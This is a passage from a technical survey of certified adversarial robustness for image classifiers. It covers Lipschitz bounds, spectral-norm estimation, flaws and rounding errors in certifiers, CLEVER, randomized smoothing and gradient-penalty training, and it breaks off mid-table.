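On CIFAR-10, the global bound certified 46.1% of predictions as stable, whether or not they were correct, and attacks showed that at least 33.4% of test inputs were not robust. The remaining 20.5% are undecided. Murray takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose for that network.

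Even the tightest bound cannot certify more robustness than a network has, so Brau and colleagues stress that training has to produce margins that are large relative to L.

### Approaching a layer norm from below or above

Computing the layer product requires the spectral norm of each layer, which software has to approximate. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random vector v of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that M amplifies most, and ‖Mv‖ approaches the spectral norm but never exceeds it, because the norm is the largest value of ‖Mv‖ over all unit vectors. Stopping early therefore gives a norm that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

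Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with A₀ = M and computes A₁ = A₀ᵀA₀, A₂ = A₁ᵀA₁ and so on, which squares the spectral norm at every step. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, so after n steps

‖M‖₂ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

Squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others, so the bound tightens quickly. The table shows both methods for a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, whose norm is 2. Power iteration starts from a vector with 1% of its length in the direction the matrix stretches most.

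| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.002 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.037 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.368 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 1.993 | 2.000 |

After three steps, power iteration gives 1.368 instead of 2. If the same happened in ten layers, the product would be too small by a factor of about 45. The certificates might still be correct, because the exact product usually overestimates L, but they would be unproven.

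Each step of Gram iteration multiplies two full matrices, while power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector. The Frobenius norm of M itself would be an upper bound that takes less computation, but in Murray's networks such simple formulas overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, this inflates the product of the norms by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

### Faults in a published certifier

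Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make an existing certifier issue false certificates. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released that certifier with their method for training robust networks.

The first is a bug in the calculation of Lipschitz constants for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with no defense to an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Because ReLU(z/2) is half of ReLU(z), the two changes cancel, leaving the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. But the certifier computed very small constants and gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58.

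Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images that the certifier had declared robust, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images can be robust there. Tobler and colleagues also criticize the certifier for relying on early stopping of power iteration, but that did not cause these failures. They warn that someone could publish a model with manipulated weights, and that users who checked it with this certifier would believe a false claim of robustness.

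The second fault is in how the certifier compared scores. It accepted any output in which all scores were equal, at every radius, although the margin is then zero. Attackers who know the weights can use gradient descent to find an input that makes every score zero, as Tobler and colleagues did for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The third fault comes from rounding, which can make the computed Lipschitz constant exactly 0 when the weights are extremely small. Every radius would then look safe.

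These attacks show that errors in a program can make its certificates wrong even when the theorem it applies is correct. They require manipulated weights or specially made inputs, so they aren't evidence that the certifier's results for normally trained networks are wrong.

To rule out such errors, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Their program computes a separate bound for each pair of classes. It multiplies the norms of all layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. An output passes if the top score leads every other score by more than ε times the bound for that pair. The program uses Gram iteration and represents all numbers as exact fractions, which makes it slow. Computing the norm of the first layer of a CIFAR-10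 network takes tens of hours.

### Rounding in the network itself

Even a correct certifier can issue a false certificate, because its proof applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and are rounded after each operation. A tiny change in the input can change how a value rounds. The output then jumps by a fixed amount, however small the input change, so the network as executed has no finite Lipschitz constant.

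Murray tested whether the slack in the layer product is large enough to absorb these jumps, using the verified certifier and its three image networks in the common 32-bit format. A search near the decision boundaries found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), a search found no ordinary 8-bit images that refuted the certificates of test images.

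The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost completely, and constants added to neurons don't affect the Lipschitz bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.52 and subtracting it again gives 0.5.

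The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classifies differently. The same alteration led to 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates on that dataset). The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss false certificates.

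Murray adds a separate allowance for rounding, because a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. The margin must exceed Lε plus a bound on the rounding errors at the input and everywhere in the ball around it. The resulting certifier rejected every false certificate from these searches. It computes layer norms by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, which cuts the time for the CIFAR-10 network to 19.5 seconds.

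The allowance lowers certified accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 36.0% to 17.0%, because the rounding bound grows with the norm of the input vector, which is about 200 times the certified radius there. Measuring part of the actual rounding error against a 64-bit run of the same network raises this to 27.5%. The linear relaxation's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops further, from 41.3% to 0.02% with its 32-bit setting, and even an accounting that Murray deliberately made too lenient gives only 3.0%.

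Neither certifier has a machine-checked guarantee covering every step from theorem to deployed network. The program by Tobler and colleagues is verified but assumes exact arithmetic in the network. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theorems, which account for rounding, but the certifier that applies them is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. The theorems also assume standard rounding rules, which some specialized hardware does not follow.

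## Statistical evidence: sampled gradients and randomized smoothing

Sampling gradients takes far less computation than finding a tight upper bound on L. Random samples can estimate the mean of a quantity with known bounds to a stated accuracy and confidence, whatever the input dimension. Estimating its maximum with the same guarantee requires further assumptions, because the samples may all miss a steep region.

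### What a clean sample proves

Suppose we draw n inputs at random and the classifier fails on none of them. If its true failure share is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 draws, the share of failures is below about 0.03%. This bound holds for any classifier, but only for the distribution the draws come from. If the draws are test inputs, it applies to the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If they are random perturbations of one image, it applies to the share of the ball around that image that the classifier gets wrong. In both cases, an attacker may still be able to find a point in the remaining 0.03%, as on the earlier grid of spikes.

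Hoeffding's inequality plays the same role for means. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, the mean of 10,000 draws is within 0.014 of the true mean with 95% confidence. If the quantity lies between 0 and B, this margin is B times larger.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in a sampled average gradient norm only if we know an upper limit on the norm, and that limit is the Lipschitz constant itself. For Finlay and Oberman's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, even if the largest sampled value of 122 were the true limit, the inequality would guarantee the mean of 3.05 only to within 1.7 after 10,000 draws. The true limit may also be higher. A slope of 10 million on one input in a million would add 10 to the average, and a sample of 10,000 would miss it 99% of the time. We can therefore use samples to prove that an average gradient norm is large, but to prove that it is small we also need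 a known limit on the slope.

To bound a maximum from samples, we need to know how the function behaves between them. A curvature bound would be enough, but placing a sample within ε/2 of every point in a ball of radius ε takes at least 2^d samples in d dimensions, or about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Estimating a maximum with CLEVER

Weng and colleagues avoided this by assuming a shape for the distribution of the largest gradients. Their method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates the slope in Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate. For an image x, its predicted class c and a rival class j, it has four steps:

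1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius R around x, and compute the dual norm of the gradient of F_c − F_j at each.
2. Keep only the largest of these norms, and repeat the draw until there are 500 such batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Under this distribution, the chance that a batch maximum is at most y is exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y below a, so a is the upper limit.
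4. Use the fitted limit a as the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the smaller of (F_c(x) − F_j(x))/a and R.

The score for an attack towards any class is the smallest score over all rivals. Each image and rival requires 512,000 gradients.

By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maximum of n draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a non-trivial limit distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because the gradient norms in a ball are bounded and it is the only family with an upper bound.

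However, some bounded quantities lead to one of the other families, so boundedness alone doesn't determine which family applies. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient is constant on each linear piece, so its norm takes only finitely many values and the rescaled maximum has no non-trivial limit.

Weng and colleagues also tested the fit, and for nearly all images and networks a standard test at the 5% level did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. But this test compares the fitted curve only with the sampled maxima, and CLEVER extrapolates beyond them. Suppose the gradient norm stays below 10 on all but a trillionth of the ball and reaches 200 there. The 512,000 draws would almost certainly miss that region, the fit could look excellent, and the estimated radius would be about 20 times too large.

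The sampled points also lie far from the image. The experiments used R = 5, and in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of an L2 ball of that radius lies within 0.01 of its surface. Nearly all the sampled points for CIFAR-10 are therefore noisy images at a distance of almost 5, while attacks on these networks often succeed at a distance of about 0.2.

In 1996, Wood and Zhang applied extreme-value theory to the slopes between pairs of sampled points. Their method badly underestimates the maximum slope in high dimension d, because the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and the slope along it is only about 1/√d of the gradient norm. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with the runner-up class as the target, the method gave an average score of 2.195 and CLEVER gave 0.123, while a successful attack needed a perturbation of only 0.188.

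### Scores compared with attacks

A valid lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation cannot exceed the size of a successful attack. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with two attacks on eleven networks. The table shows average L2 results for some of these networks when the attack targets the runner-up class. The attack is Carlini and Wagner's, the stronger of the two in these cases.

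| Data set and network | Attack size | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 |

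In three of these rows the average score exceeds the average attack size, so at least some of the scores are not lower bounds. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score is more than twice the average attack size. Across all eleven networks and three choices of target class, the average score exceeds the average attack size in 5 of the 33 L2 comparisons.

For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues also counted the images whose score exceeded the size of the perturbation found by the attack. Under the L2 norm, these were at most 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, but 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was fairly small. The attacks may not have found the smallest perturbation, so the true share of invalid scores could be higher. Under the L∞ norm, no score exceeded the size of the attack's perturbation, but most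 were 5 to 15 times smaller.

CLEVER may still be useful for ranking networks, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10 with no fixed target class, defensive distillation raised the average L2 score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the attack size from 0.195 to 0.285, while bounded ReLU, an activation with an upper limit, lowered both. On MNIST, bounded ReLU raised the score from 0.721 to 0.833 but lowered the attack size from 1.500 to 1.337.

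### Checks against exact constants

On small networks, one can compare the estimates with the true local constant. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) used mixed-integer programming to compute this constant for two kinds of network. The first kind separates the digits 1 and 7 using three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and they computed its constant over L∞ balls of size 0.1. The second has ten inputs and synthetic training data, and for it they used the unit cube. The table gives average errors relative to the exact value.

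| Method | Type of result | Digits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% |
| Linear-programming relaxation | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Layer product | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

On the digits, the plain sampled maximum underestimated the Lipschitz constant by 42%, and fitting an extreme-value distribution, as CLEVER does, only reduced the error to 37%. An estimate that is 37% too low makes the radius computed from it 59% too large. On the synthetic data CLEVER's estimate was too high, so a fixed correction can't repair it. The upper bounds are often further from the true value, but they can support a certificate because they are never too low.

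Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network. This worst-case result doesn't rule out accurate estimates for particular networks.

Rounding errors can make the exact mixed-integer program underestimate the Lipschitz constant. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) shows this by using interval arithmetic to account for every rounding error. On a random network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, over a box of radius 10⁻⁷ that straddles two kinks, the true constant was 0.323. CLEVER gave 0.282, 13% too low, and the mixed-integer program gave 0.041, 87% too low. For larger boxes the methods agreed.

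The same work tracked small networks with a single input through training. CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average, but one epoch gave an estimate of about 127, while all others were below 4. An overestimate like this makes the radius needlessly small rather than unsafe, but it shows that the fitted limit can be unstable even in one dimension, where sampling is easiest.

### Masked gradients

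Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that sampled gradients can be uninformative for CLEVER in the same way that they are for attacks. In his example, a staircase function rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before the image reaches an undefended network. Images stored with 8 bits per value pass through practically unchanged, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero with probability 1. CLEVER then estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives the highest possible score, R.

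CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function isn't Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction δ of each step, they have a finite slope of 1/δ. With δ = 10⁻¹² and 3,072 input values, the chance that at least one of the 512,000 sampled points has a value on a ramp is about 0.16%. CLEVER would therefore almost always give the highest score to a network whose slope is up to a trillion times that of the original.

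Goodfellow's second argument is that rounding can make the computed gradient of a saturated sigmoid unit exactly zero. A user cannot tell from CLEVER's output when this has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input. CLEVER uses the scores before the final softmax, so saturation in the softmax does not affect it, and its random points are likely to lie outside a small masked region around the image. For layers without a useful derivative, they use backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique from the literature on attacks. It applies the layer as usual in the forward pass but treats it as returning its input unchanged in the backward pass.

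They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer DenseNet, either reducing the colours to 3 bits per channel or applying JPEG compression. For the runner-up class, the average L2 score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with fewer colours and 0.115 with compression, so neither transformation inflated the scores.

This works for the staircase example if the user knows the staircase is there. It doesn't work for the version with ramps, which has a derivative almost everywhere, because backpropagation correctly returns zero and nothing indicates that a layer needs replacing. Using the scores before the softmax doesn't help with saturated units deeper in the network either. The approximation estimates the slope of the network without the staircase. This estimate can show that a defense adds nothing, but it is not a bound for the defended network.

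The reply also introduces a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image and the largest curvature sampled around it. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, the new score averaged 0.026 for the runner-up class, compared with 0.024 for the original score and 0.101 for an attack. The formula resembles the curvature certificate described earlier, but estimating the largest curvature from samples has the same problem as estimating the largest slope.

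### Robustness to most perturbations

Random samples can bound the share of perturbations that cause errors but not the maximum loss over all perturbations, so one option is to require less than full robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon et al., 2022) calls a classifier robust at an input if it misclassifies at most a share ρ of the perturbations in a given set, measured under a stated distribution such as the uniform one. Sampling can test this at a single input. If the prediction is correct for 299 perturbations drawn independently from that distribution, the failure share is below 1% with 95% confidence, in any dimension.

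For a general loss, they replace the worst loss over the perturbations with the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of those perturbations. At ρ = 0 this is the essential supremum, which is slightly weaker than the true maximum because it ignores sets of zero volume, such as a single adversarial point surrounded by correctly classified ones.

Robey and colleagues argue that rare perturbations account for much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. They prove that learning to be robust to most perturbations takes no more data than ordinary learning, whereas learning to be robust to every perturbation can take arbitrarily more. When they tested robustness to 99% of the points in L∞ balls on CIFAR-10, their training method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points.

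*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposes a sliding scale between random and worst-case perturbations. As Robey and colleagues describe it, the scale uses the q-norm of the loss at each input, which is the q-th root of the loss's mean q-th power over random perturbations. At q = 1 the norm is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the essential supremum of the loss. The q-norm resembles the Sobolev seminorm S_p, but it averages the loss over perturbations of one input rather than the gradient over the data.

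Robey and colleagues object that the q-norm is hard to compute during training and that no clear rule connects q with a level of robustness. The grid of spikes illustrates both points. In a ball of radius 0.4 around a typical input, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the volume is misclassified. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the q-norm is (3 × 10⁻¹⁷)^(1/q), which is 0.02 at q = 10 and reaches 0.5 only at about q = 55. An estimate from any practical number of samples would be zero for every finite q, because none of the samples would be misclassified.

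The same classifier is robust for every practical ρ under Robey and colleagues' definition, although an attacker with a budget of 0.4 always succeeds. Both measures suit random disturbances such as sensor noise, but neither can show that a given input is safe from an attacker.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an average into a certificate, but the certificate applies to a new, smoothed classifier and not to the base classifier it is built from. The base classifier can be any classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and predicts the class that the base classifier chooses most often.

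Let h(x) be the base model's score for a class A, with values between 0 and 1. It may be a probability, or simply 1 where the model predicts A and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed score is

h̄(x) = E[h(x + η)],

where the noise η has an independent Gaussian component with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If h has no jumps, the gradient of h̄ at x is the average of the base model's gradients over the noise. Steep slopes in opposite directions cancel, and a narrow spike contributes little.

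For a score that jumps between 0 and 1, the base gradient is zero almost everywhere and its average misses the jumps. A second formula covers both cases:

∇h̄(x) = E[h(x + η) η] / σ².

We obtain it by writing the average as an integral of h times the Gaussian density centred at x. Moving x shifts the density but does not change h, so we only need to differentiate the density.

This formula limits the slope everywhere. In any direction u of length 1, the slope of h̄ is E[h(x + η) u·η]/σ², and u·η is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. Because h lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is largest if h is 1 wherever u·η is positive and 0 elsewhere. It then equals σ/√(2π), so the slope is at most

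1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

For σ = 0.5 this Lipschitz bound is about 0.80 for any base model, even one with a staircase or a million spikes, because the derivation uses no property of h except its range. The bound holds at every input and in every direction, whereas the average gradient norm S_1 describes the base model at typical inputs.

### The certified radius

The slope bound already gives a certificate. If at least 90% of the noisy copies are classified as A, another class can overtake A only after A's share has fallen to 50%. The share falls by at most 0.80 per unit of distance, so the input must move at least 0.50 for this to happen.

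Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a larger radius in 2019. One derivation uses the fact that the smoothed score can reach the maximum slope only where it equals 1/2. If the score is p, then h can equal 1 on only a share p of the noise. The slope is greatest when this share lies where u·η is largest, so that h is 1 exactly where u·η > −σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density.

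Now consider Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) instead of h̄(x). The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p, which cancels the same factor in the slope of h̄. So Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ everywhere. It is zero when A has half the votes, and the prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p is at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The table compares the two certificates at this σ.

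| Share of votes for A | Radius from the slope bound | Radius σ Φ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

With more than two classes, one can also use an upper bound p_B on every rival's share of the votes. The radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If A has 60% of the votes and no rival has more than 20%, the radius is 0.27 instead of 0.13.

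The formula is exact if a flat boundary separates the classes. In the one-variable example from the first section, with σ = 0.1, the class at x = 0.45 gets 70.9% of the votes and the radius is 0.055, the true distance to the boundary. The global Lipschitz certificate for the original scores gave a radius of only 0.005 at that point. The size of the jump in the scores doesn't affect the new radius, which is calculated only from the votes.

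Smoothing can also turn a statement about most perturbations into one about all sufficiently small ones. If 90% of the noisy copies of an image get the right label, the base classifier is robust at that image in the sense of Robey and colleagues, with Gaussian perturbations and ρ = 0.1. An attacker may still fool the base classifier with a tiny change, but if σ is 0.5, the smoothed classifier keeps its prediction for every perturbation shorter than 0.64.

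### Confidence and cost

For a deep network, nobody can exactly compute the share p of votes for class A, so the certificate needs a lower confidence bound on p. The usual procedure chooses A from a small set of noisy copies of the input, then counts its votes in a fresh set. Reusing the first set would favour a class that happened to do well in it. Each vote is an independent draw of 0 or 1, so p is a bounded mean that samples can estimate, and the binomial distribution gives a valid lower confidence bound for any base model and any input dimension.

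For example, proving that p is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence requires about 9,090 votes for A out of 10,000. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using ten times as many copies adds only about 0.3 to 0.5 to the largest radius. Certifying 10,000 test images with 100,000 copies each takes a billion runs of the network. Brau and colleagues name this amount of computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the method's two main drawbacks. Networks built to satisfy a Lipschitz bound need only one run per input and give deterministic certificates.

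The 99.9% confidence refers to the random noise samples used in certification, not to the attacker's chance of failure. Each input has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate because its samples were unrepresentative. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10, so they inflate certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average. The theorem applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed system uses finitely many copies, so its result can differ from the ideal one when the vote is close.

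Noise also makes the classification task harder. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of 28, about 43 times the certified radius of 0.64. The radius is so much smaller because an attacker moves in one direction, and in any one direction the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The base model has to classify images with this much noise, so it usually needs training on noisy images. A larger σ increases the radius for a given share of votes, but it also hides more of the image, which tends to reduce that share.

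Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so it suits the L2 norm. For L∞ attacks, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.64 certifies an L∞ radius of 0.64/√3072, or about 0.012, just under 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

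## Training experiments: penalizing the average gradient

Training a network to have a small average gradient may make it harder to attack, even though a small average gradient certifies nothing. Experiments between 2017 and 2019 found clear gains from penalizing the gradient, but adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed by an attack, usually did better. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) combined the penalty with smooth activations and came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet. These experiments measured accuracy under attack, which gives an upper estimate of robustness and not a certificate.

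### The penalty and how to compute it

Gradient-penalty training minimizes

E[ℓ(x)] + λ E‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

where E is the mean over the training inputs and the gradient norm is the dual of the attack norm. With λ = ε, this is the first-order estimate of the mean loss under attack.

Many experiments penalize the squared norm instead, which gives more weight to steep inputs. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared version from an attacker who may choose a perturbation v of any size but pays ‖v‖²/(2δ) for it. If the curvature of the loss is at most κ, a perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most ‖∇ℓ‖r + ½κr². Subtracting the payment and choosing the best r gives a net gain of at most

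δ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² / (2(1 − δκ)),

provided that δκ is below 1.

The penalty is made of derivatives, and gradient descent requires differentiating it again with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation does this in two passes. It first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then differentiates that calculation with respect to the weights.

Finlay and Oberman avoid the nested derivative with a finite difference. They compute the gradient once to find its direction d, a vector of length 1, and then penalize the square of

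(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h

for a small step h. Training treats d as fixed, so two ordinary passes of backpropagation are enough. This was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on their CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, training with the penalty took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training.

The finite difference also penalizes some curvature. If the loss has a slope of 0.5 in the direction d and a curvature of 100, a step of h = 0.01 gives 0.5 + ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, while the exact gradient norm is 0.5 whatever the curvature. But if the gradient is zero, there is no direction to test and both penalties are zero.

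### The first tests and gradient masking

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a squared L2 penalty on three datasets of small images: MNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many fonts). Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained a small convolutional network with the penalty and compared it with an undefended network, a distilled one and one adversarially trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3.

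When ε was above 0.3, the penalized network was generally the most accurate on transferred examples, which were made to fool the other networks. At smaller ε, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better. But Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under attack. The good results on transferred examples therefore do not show robustness against an attacker who knows the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen λ based on accuracy on transferred examples.

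The distilled network, by contrast, looked robust to FGSM on MNIST and notMNIST, but perturbations made for other networks fooled it easily. Its loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM returned the original images unchanged.

This is gradient masking, which Papernot and colleagues identified in 2016. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined it at length in 2018 under the name "obfuscated gradients". *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2025 review, lists the three kinds they found. Shattered gradients come from steps without a useful derivative, stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense, and vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to follow. To attack these defenses, Athalye and colleagues replaced the problematic step with a differentiable one, averaged the gradient over the randomness,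 or rewrote the input in terms of other variables.

Masking is a particular concern for gradient penalties, because they shrink the quantity that many attacks follow. Several checks can expose it:

- Accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows, since an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an attack that could change every pixel to any value still left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy, a sign that the attack had failed.
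- Accuracy should level off as the attack takes more steps. If it is still falling, the attack has not finished.
- Attacks that use the network's gradients should do at least as well as attacks that do not. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defense that compresses images before classification. It resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under attacks with substitute gradients.
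- The result should not depend heavily on the loss that the attack maximizes. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a defense with strong resistance to standard gradient attacks but almost no accuracy under an attack that used differences between scores instead of cross-entropy.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, combines several of these checks in one test. It runs gradient-based attacks on different losses and a search that uses only the network's outputs, and it counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses it and RobustBench, a public benchmark, to compare defenses.

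Weaker attacks can give noticeably higher accuracies even for a well-tested defense. In *ExGrad* (2026), an adversarially trained network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet kept 49.3% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 4/255 under ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input to increase the loss and moves it back into the allowed ball whenever it leaves. The same network kept 44.8% under AutoAttack, which is stronger.

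A large gain in accuracy under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that training a small network with reinforcement learning raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from about 5% to 56%. The paper attributes this to gradients that are hard for an attack to use, and notes that AutoAttack can find adversarial directions even when gradients are unreliable.

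### Average and maximum penalties on ReLU networks

In 2018, Finlay and colleagues penalized both the average and the largest loss gradient. They implemented the average penalty as adversarial training with a single L2 step of length 0.01, which agrees with the penalty to first order. The penalty on the largest gradient used the largest gradient norm in each batch of 128 images. Some networks also had a tanh layer before the softmax to limit the size of the scores.

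The table shows results for a 34-layer ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 under L2 PGD. The median distance is the perturbation size at which half the test images are misclassified.

| Training | Median distance | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Maximum penalty | 0.21 | 80.9% | 0.0% |
| Average penalty | 0.30 | 86.5% | 0.1% |
| Average and maximum | 0.31 | 87.5% | 0.1% |
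| Tanh layer only | 0.34 | 76.0% | 12.3% |
| Average and tanh | 0.61 | 87.3% | 12.8% |
| Average, maximum and tanh | 0.56 | 87.9% | 21.4% |

With all three measures, the median distance rose from 0.09 to 0.56, and the largest loss gradient on the test set fell from 85.2 to 9.2. Clean accuracy stayed at 95.9%. Without the maximum penalty, the median distance was even higher (0.61), so the penalty does not explain the increase. The penalty did help at the larger radius of 1.5, where it raised accuracy from 12.8% to 21.4%.

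Some of the gain from the tanh layer may come from gradient masking. Adding this layer to an otherwise undefended network raised accuracy at an L∞ radius of 8/255 from 0% to 26.7%, and tanh has very small gradients when its input is large. However, Finlay and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, on 1,000 images per network and found PGD stronger throughout, which is evidence against masking.

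Nor does the fall from 85.2 to 9.2 bound the Lipschitz constant of the loss, because both numbers are maxima over the test images.

Finlay and Oberman dropped the maximum penalty in 2019 and used the finite-difference penalty on ReLU networks. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, including the Boundary attack, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but one of the other methods found a smaller one for a significant share. The table gives their L∞ results on CIFAR-10, with a penalty on the squared L1 norm of the gradient.

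| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
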